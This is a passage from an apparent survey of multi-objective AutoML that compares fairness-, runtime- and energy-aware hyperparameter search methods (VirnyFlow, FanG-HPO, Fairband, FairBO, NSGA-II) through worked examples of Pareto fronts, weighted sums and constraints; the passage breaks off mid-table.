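Runtime depends on the machine, and more powerful machines do not speed up all models equally. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues ran four language models on several computers. A machine with an A100 graphics processor produced text faster than one with a less powerful L4 when the model was large, but more slowly when it was small. The trade-off between error and runtime may therefore differ between machines.

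CAML has a version of this problem because its random forest was trained on searches run on one type of machine. Neutatz and colleagues suggest running the same search on the old and new machines and recording how validation accuracy rises over time. If the new machine reaches in 30 seconds the accuracy that the old one reached in 50, CAML should use the search space suited to 50 seconds on the old machine when it searches for 30 seconds on the new one. This calibrates only search time, and the limits on training and prediction time would need to be calibrated separately.

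Measured runtime also depends on load. Trials that run side by side compete for memory and processors, so a configuration can take longer to train during a parallel search than when the user trains it alone. Runtime also varies when a search is repeated. In *VirnyFlow*, Herasymuk, Protsiv and Stoyanovich (2025) ran the same search ten times with different random seeds, each time for up to 200 pipelines. In one set-up, the average score was 86.45 with a standard deviation of 0.35, while the average runtime was 1,403 seconds with a standard deviation of 1,023. Some of that variation in runtime arises because each run tries different pipelines, so the standard deviation overstates the noise in timing any single pipeline.

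Noise in measured runtimes adds configurations to a Pareto front that should not be on it. If two configurations take the same time on average, the less accurate one should be excluded. But if it finishes 0.01 seconds sooner in the measured run, the more accurate one does not dominate it, so it stays on the front. Rounding runtimes, for example to the nearest 10%, would remove many such cases.

Runtimes can span several orders of magnitude. In a weighted sum, the difference between 100 and 101 seconds counts as much as the difference between 0.1 and 1.1 seconds, although the second is an elevenfold increase. Taking the logarithm of time turns equal ratios into equal differences. The same configurations stay on the Pareto front, because the logarithm preserves their order by runtime, but weighted sums, surrogate models and the hypervolume change.

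### Operation counts, model size and energy

Because clock time varies so much, many researchers use a more stable measure instead. The simplest is the number of parameters. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues tested it on two kinds of neural network. In a plain network that grew from 1 to 30 layers, parameters, operations, runtime and energy all rose in proportion to the number of layers. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, they increased the step by which the filters move. The number of parameters stayed the same, but operations, runtime and energy fell.

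Methods with different parameter counts can also have similar runtimes. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) compares methods that train one neural network to cover a whole front between prediction loss and DEO. On Adult, the proposed method added 50 parameters to an ordinary classifier and an older method added 120, but both took about 1.2 times as long to train as the classifier.

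Counting floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps, measures the work done more closely. *Resource-Aware Pareto-Optimal Automated Machine Learning Platform* uses this count in place of prediction time. The count is the same on every machine and free of noise, but it omits the time spent moving data, which limited the A100 on small language models, according to Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues. They warn that operation counts can also be unreliable guides to energy use, although operations and energy were correlated in both of the tests above. In AutoML on tables, the count also misses much of the work done by decision trees, which mostly compare values and follow branches.

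Energy measurements include the energy used to move data and are closer to what the operator pays for. Energy efficiency was also fairly consistent across hardware. It varied by less than a factor of 100 between machines for any one language model, while the most and least efficient models on a single machine differed by a factor of about 10,000. But energy is harder to measure than time. Reading a processor's power use under Linux typically requires administrator rights, and the readings from Nvidia's graphics processors have an error of about 5%. Software meters also do not detect the power a data centre uses for cooling and other overheads, which averages 0.56 watts for every watt of computing.

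Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues used energy as an objective in a search over convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Their tool, ECOpt, tried 200 designs in 61 minutes and found seven on the Pareto front. The most accurate of these classified 76.09% of the images correctly and processed 20.12 images per joule. The most efficient processed 22.84 images per joule, about 14% more, but classified only 47.17% correctly.

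Across four designs in the middle of this front, accuracy falls from 66.49% to 54.79%, while efficiency rises only from 21.67 to 21.78 images per joule, or 0.5%. Repeated energy measurements in the study varied by up to 1.5%, so some of these designs may be on the front only because of measurement error. Even if the gain is real, few users would give up about 12 percentage points of accuracy for it.

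### VirnyFlow: time as a divisor

VirnyFlow builds machine learning pipelines for tabular data and lets the user combine objectives for accuracy, fairness between groups or intersections of groups, and prediction stability. Herasymuk and colleagues prefer to call it a "design space", since the user is meant to revise the objectives as results come in. Runtime influences which pipelines VirnyFlow tries, but it is not one of these objectives.

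The system separates two decisions. It first picks a pipeline type, such as median imputation of missing values followed by a random forest, and then picks the hyperparameters. The score of a pipeline type is

s = Σ w_i μ_i + (θ / c) × Σ w_i δ_i

where w_i is the user's weight for objective i, μ_i and δ_i are the mean and standard deviation of the results so far, c is the average execution time, and θ is a risk factor. The second term is a bonus for pipeline types with variable results, because one of their configurations may turn out much better than the average. Dividing by c makes the bonus smaller for slow pipelines. The mean is not divided by time, so a slow pipeline that consistently does well keeps its high score.

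When θ = 0.5, pipeline type A, with a weighted mean of 0.80, a spread of 0.02 and an execution time of 10 seconds, scores 0.801. Type B, with a mean of 0.78, a spread of 0.10 and a time of 2 seconds, scores 0.805. If B took 20 seconds, its score would drop to 0.7825.

VirnyFlow then chooses among pipeline types at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores. Between these two, B would be chosen 50.1% of the time if it takes 2 seconds and 49.4% if it takes 20, so a tenfold difference in runtime barely changes the choice. The result also depends on the unit of time. If c were in minutes, the bonuses would be 60 times as large and the fast version of B would be chosen 73% of the time. In a set proportion of cases, VirnyFlow ignores the scores and picks an untried pipeline type at random.

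Once it has a pipeline type, VirnyFlow uses Bayesian optimisation to propose k sets of hyperparameters, with some random ones mixed in. It can first train each candidate on part of the training data and compute a weighted sum of its errors on all objectives. If this combined error on the rows used for training is higher than the lowest test error of any earlier pipeline, VirnyFlow stops evaluating that candidate. Models usually do better on their own training rows than on new ones, so a candidate that does badly on its training rows is unlikely to beat the earlier pipeline. This reasoning is sensible for prediction errors but less so for fairness gaps, which can be larger on the training rows than on new data.

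In practice this pruning saved little time. On a heart disease dataset with 70,000 rows, 200 pipelines took 653 seconds without partial training and 651 seconds with one check at half the data. With checks at 10%, 50% and 75%, they took 1,403 seconds, because every surviving pipeline had to be trained four times.

#### An hour against auto-sklearn and Alpine Meadow

Herasymuk and colleagues compared VirnyFlow with auto-sklearn and Alpine Meadow. They took the pruning rule and the idea for the score from Alpine Meadow, which is an interactive AutoML system. Each system had 60 minutes per run and used the same model types and computing resources. The tasks were to predict diabetes (952 people), employment (15,000) and public health insurance (50,000). The table gives averages over ten runs, with gaps shown as absolute values. F1 combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive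 predictions that are correct. Label stability measures how much 50 models trained on different samples of the data agree.

| Task and measure | Auto-sklearn | Alpine Meadow | VirnyFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes: F1 | 0.892 | 0.915 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes: label stability | 0.904 | 0.889 | 0.908 |
| Employment: F1 | 0.808 | 0.809 | 0.811 |
| Employment: DEO, non-White women and everyone else | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
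| Insurance: F1 | 0.633 | 0.628 | 0.596 |
| Insurance: DSP by sex | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Insurance: DSP by race | 0.177 | 0.178 | 0.068 |

Herasymuk and colleagues conclude that VirnyFlow outperforms auto-sklearn and Alpine Meadow, but on the employment task the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The effect is large on the insurance task, where DSP by race fell by 0.11 and F1 by 0.037. But auto-sklearn and Alpine Meadow optimised only F1, so nothing in their searches favoured fairer models. The comparison therefore shows that including fairness in the objectives changes the result, but not that VirnyFlow would find a better front in an hour than another search with the same objectives.

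#### More processors and more candidates

VirnyFlow can spread its trials over several machines, while the tested versions of the two systems it was compared with were limited to one machine with 32 workers (one processor core each). VirnyFlow ran 200 pipelines 7.07 times as fast with 128 workers as with one on the heart data, and 5.03 times as fast on an employment dataset with 200,000 rows. With fewer than eight workers, it was less efficient than the other two systems because its message system uses computing resources.

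The user waits a seventh as long but reserves 128 times as many cores, which comes to 18 times as much total processor time. Some of this increase is unavoidable because, with 200 pipelines and 128 workers, most workers get only one or two pipelines, and many sit idle while the slowest pipelines finish. Search time is therefore a poor measure of how much money or energy a parallel search uses.

The number of candidates per step, k, offers a cheaper way to save time. A larger k gives the workers more to do between updates of the optimiser, but the later candidates in each batch cannot benefit from the results of the earlier ones. Herasymuk and colleagues varied k on two datasets, using the average of F1 and the fairness measures as the score:

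| Candidates per step (k) | Heart: score | Heart: runtime | Insurance: score | Insurance: runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.31 | 1,049 s | 83.05 | 1,411 s |
| 2 | 86.30 | 917 s | 82.90 | 1,095 s |
| 4 | 86.28 | 781 s | 82.97 | 1,036 s |
| 8 | 86.17 | 786 s | 83.02 | 1,261 s |
| 16 | 86.08 | 724 s | 82.82 | 909 s |
| 32 | 85.95 | 585 s | 82.91 | 868 s |

Increasing the number of candidates, k, from 1 to 32 cut runtime by 44% on the heart data and 38% on the insurance data, and lowered the scores by 0.36 and 0.14 points. Herasymuk and colleagues recommend k = 4. However, the scores on the insurance data show no clear trend, and the standard deviations between runs (0.14 to 0.91 points) are mostly as large as the losses, so a user who needs shorter runtimes could reasonably choose a larger k.

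### FanG-HPO: cheaper estimates of error and fairness

FanG-HPO, short for fair and green hyperparameter optimisation, saves time by testing some configurations on half the data. It has two objectives, error and DSP, both estimated by ten-fold cross-validation. If a dataset has several protected attributes, it uses the largest DSP. A test has a nominal cost of 1 on the full dataset and 0.5 on a random half.

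The method fits a separate Gaussian process for each objective on each source of data, which makes four in all. Each step then works as follows:

1. For each objective, keep the half-data results that agree with the full-data model to within one standard deviation of that model's uncertainty.
2. Fit a combined model to these results and all the full-data results.
3. Choose the configuration with the largest expected increase in hypervolume, the volume of objective space that the front dominates.
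4. Choose the full or half dataset by multiplying its cost by its disagreement with the full-data model, and taking the smaller product.

As published, the last rule would always select the full dataset, because that dataset's disagreement with itself is 0. The formula presumably leaves something out. Another rule forces a full test whenever the combined model contains more half-data results than full-data results.

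The developers tested FanG-HPO on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and a dataset of American law students, using neural networks, random forests, support vector machines and XGBoost, an implementation of boosted trees. They compared it with the multi-fidelity search of Schmucker and colleagues and with BoTorch-MOMF, a Bayesian method that treats the amount of data as another setting to choose. The Schmucker search ran first, with 200 configurations, and its total nominal cost became the budget for the other two. Both also started from some of the configurations it had tried, so the three searches were not independent. The developers repeated the comparison ten times for each combination of dataset and model.

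For neural networks and XGBoost, FanG-HPO and BoTorch-MOMF reached a larger hypervolume than the search by Schmucker and colleagues at the same nominal cost. For support vector machines, FanG-HPO was among the best on all four datasets. For random forests, however, the search by Schmucker and colleagues stayed ahead almost everywhere, and no method found a wide range of compromises. XGBoost gave the best fronts overall.

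Measured runtimes broadly agreed with this ranking. FanG-HPO's trials took less time than those of the search by Schmucker and colleagues, and often less than BoTorch-MOMF's, even though FanG-HPO used the full dataset more often than either. Its developers use runtime as a proxy for energy and emissions, which they did not measure. This is defensible because all three methods ran on the same kind of virtual machine. The nominal costs are cruder, since training a support vector machine on half the rows usually takes well under half the time, and a cost of 0.5 therefore understates the saving.

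Halving the data also makes DSP estimates noisier. Half of German Credit is 500 people, so each of the ten validation folds has 50, about 15 of them women. If a model approves 70% of both men and women, chance alone would produce an average absolute gap of about 0.11 in folds of this size, compared with 0.08 in folds from the full dataset. If the search averages the gaps over the folds, the half-data estimates of DSP will be too high, especially for the fairest models.

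### Accuracy, fairness and time on one front

Very few studies, if any, put predictive performance, a fairness gap and runtime on the same Pareto front. VirnyFlow and FanG-HPO optimise accuracy and fairness, and use time to guide or shorten the search. ECOpt optimises accuracy and energy, but not fairness. The survey by Karl and colleagues covers prediction time and fairness, but as examples of objectives for different applications. Pfisterer and colleagues designed their system to accept either objective, but their income example uses error and a fairness gap, and they suggest interpretability as a third goal. Schmucker, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-objective Asynchronous Successive Halving*, tested their method separately on neural network design and on fairness.

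In 2020, Schmucker and colleagues optimised error and three fairness metrics (DSP, DEO and DFP), in combinations of two to four objectives. Simões and Correia mistakenly write that they also optimised "time efficiency". Time is on the horizontal axis of their graphs, which show how quickly each search method approaches the best known front. A method can find that front quickly even if every model on it is slow to train or to make predictions.

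The choice of test data may partly explain the gap. Researchers who optimise speed or energy often use image collections such as CIFAR-10, whose pictures of animals and vehicles have no protected attributes. Fairness researchers mostly use tabular datasets such as Adult, on which many models train in seconds.

Combining the results of two separate searches does not fill the gap. Consider three models:

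| Model | Error | DSP | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1 ms |
| B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 60 ms |
| C | 0.16 | 0.05 | 5 ms |

A search over error and DSP would discard C because B is better on both, and a search over error and prediction time would discard it because A is better on both. With all three objectives, no other model dominates C, because it is fairer than A and twelve times as fast as B. Only C would suit a lender that needs an answer within 10 milliseconds and a DSP of at most 0.05.

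## Dominance, weights and constraints

Whether a model belongs on the Pareto front depends on which objectives count and which other models are available. Take m objectives f_1, …, f_m, all to be minimised. Configuration x dominates configuration x′ if

f_i(x) ≤ f_i(x′) for every objective i, and f_j(x) < f_j(x′) for at least one objective j.

A search evaluates only some of the possible configurations, so it is not guaranteed to find the true Pareto front. It returns the configurations in its archive that no other archived configuration dominates. Finding these among 200 configurations takes at most 19,900 pairwise comparisons, which is negligible compared with training. If each of two configurations is better on some objective, neither dominates the other, so dominance gives no reason to prefer either. Karl and colleagues call the non-dominated configurations the Pareto set and their objective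 values the Pareto front, but many authors use "Pareto front" for both.

### Seven models and their front

Suppose a search has tried seven models:

| Model | Error | DSP | Training time | Dominated on error and DSP by | Dominated on all three by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.18 | 60 s | none | none |
| B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 40 s | none | none |
| C | 0.16 | 0.09 | 5 s | none | none |
| D | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2 s | none | none |
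| E | 0.17 | 0.11 | 50 s | B, C | B, C |
| F | 0.24 | 0 | 0.1 s | none | none |
| G | 0.165 | 0.12 | 1 s | B, C | none |

B dominates E because it makes fewer errors, has a smaller gap and trains faster, so no sensible user would pick E, whatever their priorities. C also dominates E.

On error and DSP alone, B and C both dominate G, so the front is A, B, C, D and F. When training time is also an objective, B and C no longer dominate G, because G trains in 1 second while B takes 40 and C takes 5. G then joins the front, which has six models.

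Dropping an objective can shrink the front just as easily. On error and time alone, G dominates D. On DSP and time alone, F, which is no better than a constant classifier, dominates all the others.

### Weighted sums and the points they miss

Six models are easy to compare, but a real front may have dozens, and the user can deploy only one. Scalarisation avoids the full front by turning the objectives into a single number before the search starts. The commonest form is a weighted sum:

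minimise w_1 f_1(x) + … + w_m f_m(x)

If all the weights are positive, the configuration that minimises the weighted sum is on the front, because any configuration that dominated it would have a lower sum. Karl and colleagues state this for weights of zero as well, but that is too strong. If DSP and time had zero weight, an eighth model with an error of 0.14 and a DSP of 0.25 would tie with A, although A could dominate it. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) gives the correct condition.

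The converse fails even with positive weights: some points on the front do not minimise any weighted sum. Consider three models with objective values (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). None dominates another, so all three are on the front. Give the first objective a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1. The sums are then

- 1 − w for (0, 1)
- w for (1, 0)
- 0.6w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 for (0.6, 0.6).

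The weights w and 1 − w add up to 1, so the smaller is at most 0.5. Therefore, for any w, one of the first two models beats the third.

The same thing happens to C among the seven models if the user weighs only error and DSP. If w is the weight on error, the weighted sum selects A when w is above 0.89, B between 0.62 and 0.89, D between 0.33 and 0.62, and F below 0.33. B beats C whenever w is above 0.5, and D beats C whenever w is below 0.64, so no weight selects C. On a graph of error against DSP, C lies slightly on the worse side of the straight line from B to D. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a chat interface for problems with several objectives, calls such points unsupported.

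Missing C can matter even though it lies very close to the line. If a user needs a DSP of at most 0.09, the best model that a weighted sum can find is D, with an error of 0.20 instead of C's 0.16. The loss is greater when the whole front is concave, because linear weights then reach only the two extreme solutions, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows. For accuracy and fairness, one of those extremes may be the constant classifier.

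### The Chebyshev form

The Chebyshev form minimises the largest weighted objective instead of the sum:

minimise max_i w_i (f_i(x) − z_i)

Here z_i is the best value that any configuration achieves on objective i alone. This value is unknown in advance, so the search uses the best one found so far.

For the three points in the proof, z is (0, 0). With equal weights of 0.5, the first two models score 0.5 and the third scores 0.3, so the Chebyshev form selects the third. It does so for any w between 0.375 and 0.625. The Chebyshev form can also select C. With a weight of 0.8 on error and 0.2 on DSP, and z = (0.14, 0), C scores 0.018 and B has the next-lowest score, 0.020.

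Each point on the front can, in principle, be selected by some set of weights, whatever the front's shape. However, the maximum depends only on the worst objective, so the search might return a dominated model. For example, a fourth model with values (0.5, 0.6) dominates (0.6, 0.6), but both score 0.3 with equal weights of 0.5. Adding a small multiple of the weighted sum to the maximum breaks such ties in favour of the dominating model.

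Another variant replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) proves that this version can still reach the whole front under mild conditions, if the approximation is close enough. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn to allocate resources, the smooth version was the most robust option by hypervolume on strongly non-convex fronts. However, smoothness mainly helps gradient-based methods, and gradients aren't available in most AutoML searches.

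De Weer and colleagues compared a method closely related to the Chebyshev form with weighted sums and constraints on the design of mechanical structures. Depending on the shape of the front, the weighted sums and constraints left gaps in some parts of it and clusters of solutions in others. The Chebyshev-like method handled jumps, dents and sharp bends in the front better.

### Fairband: a weight that changes during the search

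Despite these problems, weighted sums are popular because they work with any single-objective search method without modifying it. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, added a weighted sum to Hyperband, a multi-fidelity method, and called the result Fairband.

Hyperband runs a series of tournaments. In the first, it trains 81 random configurations on 1.2% of the training data and keeps the best 27. It trains those on 3.7% of the data, keeps nine, and continues until it trains one configuration on all the data. Later tournaments start with fewer configurations and more data, and the last trains five configurations in full. Altogether, Hyperband tries 143 configurations with about as much computation as training 24 in full.

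Fairband changes only the score that decides which configurations survive:

score = α × performance + (1 − α) × fairness

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The user can fix α, for example at 0.5. In the variant FB-auto, the search recalculates it in every round:

α = 0.5 + 0.5 × (mean fairness − mean performance)

If the models in a round average 0.7 for performance and 0.4 for fairness, α is 0.35, so fairness gets nearly two thirds of the weight. Early models have seen little data and tend to predict badly, which raises α. As later models improve, the weight moves towards fairness. After the last tournament, FB-auto calculates α once more from all the configurations it has tried and uses that value to pick the winner. The rule does not suit Bayesian optimisation, whose surrogate model needs a score defined the same way throughout the search.

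Cruz and colleagues justify the rule as a way to balance metrics with different ranges, but the rule depends on the metrics' averages, not their ranges. Suppose every model has a performance between 0.94 and 0.96, while fairness varies from 0.40 to 0.90 with a mean of 0.65. FB-auto sets α to 0.35 even though performance already varies far less than fairness, so differences in fairness determine almost every comparison.

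#### Bank fraud

In their main test, Cruz and colleagues (2021) used more than 500,000 bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. They measured performance as recall, the share of fraud that the model catches, with the threshold set to reject at most 5% of legitimate applicants. They measured fairness as the lowest false positive rate of any age group divided by the highest. Setting the threshold this way also excludes models that look fair because they reject nobody.

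Cruz and colleagues added three public datasets. For Donors Choose, models flag 1,000 school projects at risk of missing their funding, and fairness compares schools by poverty level. For Adult, the positive class is a low income, as if the model were selecting people for aid, and fairness compares men and women. For COMPAS, it compares racial groups. Performance on all three is precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. The table gives test results in per cent, averaged over 15 runs, with performance first and fairness second:

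| Dataset | Hyperband | Fairband, α = 0.5 | FB-auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank fraud | 68.4 / 35.2 | 52.6 / 81.3 | 64.0 / 74.2 |
| Donors Choose | 53.6 / 35.0 | 50.4 / 85.5 | 50.7 / 86.5 |
| Adult | 99.0 / 54.1 | 92.3 / 89.5 | 91.6 / 90.9 |
| COMPAS | 73.6 / 51.2 | 67.6 / 80.7 | 70.1 / 90.0 |

On the fraud data, FB-auto raised the fairness score by 111% and lowered recall by 6%. Cruz and colleagues calculate that the bank would approve 411 more legitimate older applicants a month. The bank would also miss about 37 more frauds a month, by a rough calculation from the size of the dataset. Because the threshold holds the overall rejection rate of legitimate applicants near 5%, most of the extra approvals for older people probably mean extra rejections for younger ones.

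Percentages can make the losses look smaller than they are. On Adult, precision fell by about 7%, so the share of aid going to people with higher incomes rose from 1% to 8.4%.

The size of the fairness gain is also uncertain. In the 2020 paper, FB-auto's fairness score on the fraud data was almost the same, at 74.9, but ordinary Hyperband scored 43.9 instead of 35.2, so the improvement was 71%. Across that paper's four datasets, fairness rose by an average of 93% and performance fell by 7%.

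Most of the benefit comes from the score, not from Hyperband. With α fixed at 0.5, even random search raised fairness on the fraud data from 45.0 to 68.6, while recall fell from 68.1 to 62.6. FB-auto was better on both measures, but by only 5.6 and 1.4 points. A form of Bayesian optimisation with the same fixed weight reached a fairness of 80.0 and a recall of 59.2.

Cruz and colleagues also let FB-auto choose a decision tree trained with exponentiated gradient, a method that enforces a fairness constraint during training. On the fraud data, one such tree was on the Pareto front, but FB-auto always selected boosted trees that had no fairness training. Searching over many ordinary models can therefore be a serious alternative to a dedicated fairness method, at least when the search space is broad.

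#### Is the front convex enough?

Cruz and colleagues defend the weighted sum because the fronts they plot for three datasets look mostly convex, and a weighted sum misses little on a convex front. They also cite earlier work in which searches using scores closer to the Chebyshev form found improvements more slowly. However, three plots are limited evidence, and they show only performance against a single fairness metric. A front that looks convex overall can also still contain models like C.

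A single value of α also yields a single compromise. To trace a front, the user has to repeat the search with other weights, and evenly spaced weights do not give evenly spaced models. Some later methods draw new weights at random during one search instead.

### Limits instead of weights

The second way to avoid a full front is to minimise one objective and set limits on the others:

minimise f_1(x) subject to f_2(x) ≤ ε_2, …, f_m(x) ≤ ε_m

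This is known as the ε-constraint method. Unlike a weighted sum, it can find C, because C has the lowest error of the models whose DSP is at most 0.09. De Weer and colleagues cite a theorem that any point on the front is a solution for some choice of limits, whatever the front's shape. Setting each limit to that point's own value achieves this.

Limits are easier to explain than weights but can have abrupt effects. If the user allows a DSP of at most 0.05 and a training time of at most 1 second, only F qualifies. Raising the time limit to 2 seconds would change the choice to D, which cuts the error from 0.24 to 0.20.

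Some limits rule out every model. For example, none of the seven models has both an error of at most 0.18 and a DSP of at most 0.05. A limit on DSP alone can always be met if the search space includes a constant classifier, but a constant classifier doesn't give useful predictions.

### Fair Bayesian Optimization

Fair Bayesian Optimization, or FairBO, applies a limit on unfairness during the search. CAML, described earlier, gives a negative score to a configuration that breaks a limit. FairBO also predicts whether an untried configuration will meet the limit, so it can avoid training many that will not. Perrone and colleagues built it as follows:

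1. Train a few random configurations, five in the experiments, and record each one's error and fairness gap.
2. Fit two Gaussian processes to the results, one that predicts error and one that predicts the gap.
3. For each candidate, calculate the expected improvement over the most accurate configuration that meets the limit.
4. Multiply this by the probability that the candidate meets the limit.
5. Train the candidate with the highest product, add its results and return to step 2.

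When the budget runs out, FairBO returns the most accurate configuration that met the fairness limit. Until it finds one, step 3 has no configuration to improve on, so the search tries the candidate most likely to meet the limit.

The probability comes from the second Gaussian process. If it predicts a gap with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

P(gap ≤ ε) = Φ((ε − μ) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose the limit is 0.05. One candidate has an expected improvement of 0.0040 and a predicted gap of 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its probability of meeting the limit is Φ(−1) = 0.16, so the product is 0.0006. Another has an expected improvement of only 0.0011, but its predicted gap is 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Its probability is Φ(1) = 0.84 and its product is 0.0009, so FairBO trains it first.

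With several fairness limits, FairBO can record only whether a configuration meets all of them, or it can model each gap separately and multiply the probabilities of meeting each limit. Multiplying assumes the gaps are independent, which DSP, DEO and DFP are not. If a configuration has a 50% chance of meeting each of three limits, and always meets either all or none, the true chance of meeting all three is 50%, but the product is 12.5%.

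*From Models to Systems* (2024), on fairness in recommender systems, raises a similar objection to step 4, which treats accuracy and fairness as independent. If the most accurate configurations also tend to have the largest gaps, the product overstates how much fair improvement to expect. That paper uses expected gains in hypervolume instead. The objection is mathematically sound, but FairBO uses the product only to decide what to train next, so a poor estimate wastes trials without making an unfair configuration count as fair.

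#### Experiments with a fixed limit

Perrone and colleagues tested FairBO on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, with ten repetitions. When they tuned random forests with a DSP limit of 0.05, FairBO was quicker than random search or ordinary Bayesian optimisation to find accurate models within the limit. On Adult it was five times as fast as random search.

In one run on the Adult dataset, ordinary Bayesian optimisation kept testing accurate models with large fairness gaps and never found one within the fairness limit. Random search found some within the limit, but they were no more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone. FairBO spent more of its trials on models that were both useful and within the limit.

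FairBO lost relatively little accuracy on Adult with a limit of 0.05 on DFP, then on DFP and DEO, and finally on all three gaps. However, even a weak model can score high accuracy on that dataset.

Perrone and colleagues also compared FairBO, tuning an ordinary linear model, with methods designed for fairness. Each method had 100 tuning trials and a DSP limit of 0.1. The first three in the table change how a linear model is trained, and the next two change the data. The figures are validation errors:

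| Method | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERM | 0.164 | 0.185 | 0.285 |
| Zafar | 0.187 | 0.272 | 0.411 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.237 | 0.227 | 0.327 |
| FERM preprocessing | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.343 |
| SMOTE | 0.178 | 0.206 | 0.321 |
| FairBO | 0.175 | 0.196 | 0.307 |

Only FERM, which builds a fairness constraint into training, beat FairBO. It did so on all three datasets, but it works only for a narrow class of models and one definition of fairness. FairBO's lead over SMOTE on Adult is within the reported uncertainty. Adversarial debiasing did no better on Adult than a constant prediction. FairBO can also tune the settings of other fairness methods, which improved both Zafar's method and adversarial debiasing.

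Perrone and colleagues analysed 1,000 random configurations for each combination of algorithm and dataset to find out which hyperparameters affect DSP. Those that control regularisation, such as maximum tree depth in random forests, usually mattered most. When the researchers fixed the most important hyperparameter at its default value, fewer configurations met the fairness limit. A user who leaves such hyperparameters out of the search space may therefore wrongly conclude that a fairness limit is too strict.

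#### A limit met on validation data

All these results come from validation data, which FairBO also used to select its models. Weerts and colleagues warn that a model can meet a limit on validation data and still break it on new data. The risk is considerable on German Credit, as in the FanG-HPO example. With 300 people in the validation set and the same 70% approval rate for men and women, the measured difference in approval rates has a standard error of about 0.06, larger than the strictest limit Perrone and colleagues set.

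In the 2020 Fairband paper, FB-auto's models for COMPAS had an average fairness score of 97.0 on validation data but only 41.6 on test data. Cruz and colleagues attribute the drop to the small dataset and a target false positive rate of 2%, which leaves very few false positives to compare. In the 2021 paper, the target was 10% and the score fell only from 95.8 to 90.0. A user with a firm limit should therefore search with a stricter limit than they need and check the final model on separate data.

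### Lexicographic ordering

A user who cannot specify weights or limits may still know which objective matters most. Lexicographic ordering compares models on the most important objective first and uses the next only to break ties. Freitas (2024), in *The Case for Hybrid Multi-Objective Optimisation in High-Stakes Machine Learning Applications*, argues that people find it easier to rank objectives than to justify a weight of 0.8 rather than 0.67.

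Exact ties are rare, so without a tolerance the lower-priority objectives seldom affect the choice and can end up much worse. *ParetoChat* gives an example with 449 delivery orders. Putting the couriers' travel time to pickups first cut it to 336 minutes, but deliveries were 1,629 minutes late in total. Equal weights gave 476 minutes of travel and 368 minutes of delay.

Freitas therefore treats small differences, typically 1% to 5% of an objective's range, as ties. But the winner can then depend on the order in which the search compares the models. Suppose the search ranks the seven models by error first, with a tolerance of 0.01, and by DSP second, with no tolerance. B beats A, because their errors tie and B has the smaller gap. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because its error is 0.02 lower. To avoid this cycle, the search can keep every model within 0.01 of the lowest error,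 here A and B, and choose the one with the smallest gap, which is B.

### When to use a limit, a weight or a front

Constraints are better when a threshold is known in advance. Perrone and colleagues compared FairBO with two Bayesian methods that search for the whole Pareto front, ParEGO and one from the Dragonfly library. Each method tuned random forests on the Adult dataset with the same number of trials. ParEGO and the Dragonfly method found better fronts overall, but FairBO found better models with a DSP of at most 0.05 because it focused its trials on that region. The comparison covers only one dataset and one model type, but the same reasoning should apply more widely.

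Researchers disagree about whether the law supplies such thresholds. Perrone and colleagues cite the 80% rule as an example. Weerts and colleagues reply that it applies to a narrow area of American labour law, and that European anti-discrimination law depends too much on context to yield a fixed number. The 80% rule also concerns a ratio, so a limit on DSP does not enforce it. Limits on runtime are often easier to justify, as when a payment system must answer within 10 milliseconds.

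A weighted sum makes sense when the user knows how much of one objective they would give up to improve another. Cruz and colleagues give the example of an organisation that would pay a certain amount for each false positive it avoids in a disadvantaged group. Without such a figure, the user has to guess the weights and learns what they imply only after the search.

If preferences are unknown, or several people have to agree on them, a front is more useful. It shows that moving from A to B cuts DSP by 0.08 and raises error by 0.01, while moving from B to C raises error by the same amount but cuts DSP by only 0.01. Few people could state a sensible limit before seeing those figures. A front also helps if requirements change. If a regulator lowers the permitted DSP from 0.10 to 0.05, a user with the full front can switch from B to D at once, whereas a user who searched with the old limit may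 have to search again.

The two approaches can also be combined. Weerts and colleagues suggest searching only the part of the front that users could accept. With a maximum DSP of 0.10 and a maximum error of 0.20, that part contains B, C and D, so the search does not need to use trials to improve A or F.

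## Algorithms that search for the whole front

A search with fixed weights or limits finds one compromise per run. To find the whole front in a single run, an algorithm must be able to rank two configurations when neither dominates the other. It must also spread its results along the front, because ten nearly identical models give the user little more choice than one.

### NSGA-II: sorting a population into fronts

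NSGA-II, which Deb and colleagues published in 2002, is still among the most widely used evolutionary algorithms for several objectives. It keeps a population of N configurations and repeats these steps:

1. Create N new configurations by crossover and mutation, and train them.
2. Pool the old and new configurations. Those that no other dominates form the first front. Set them aside, find the non-dominated ones among the rest to form the second front, and continue until every configuration has a front.
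3. Fill the next population one front at a time, until a front no longer fits completely.
4. From that front, keep the configurations with the largest crowding distance.

Crowding distance measures how much empty space surrounds a configuration. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the front by that objective and divides the difference between a configuration's two neighbours by the front's range. It then sums the results across objectives. The best and worst configurations on each objective get an infinite distance.

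In the earlier example with seven models, A, B, C, D and F form the first front on error and DSP, and E and G form the second. The crowding distances in the first front are:

| Model | Error | DSP | Share from error | Share from DSP | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.18 | | | infinite |
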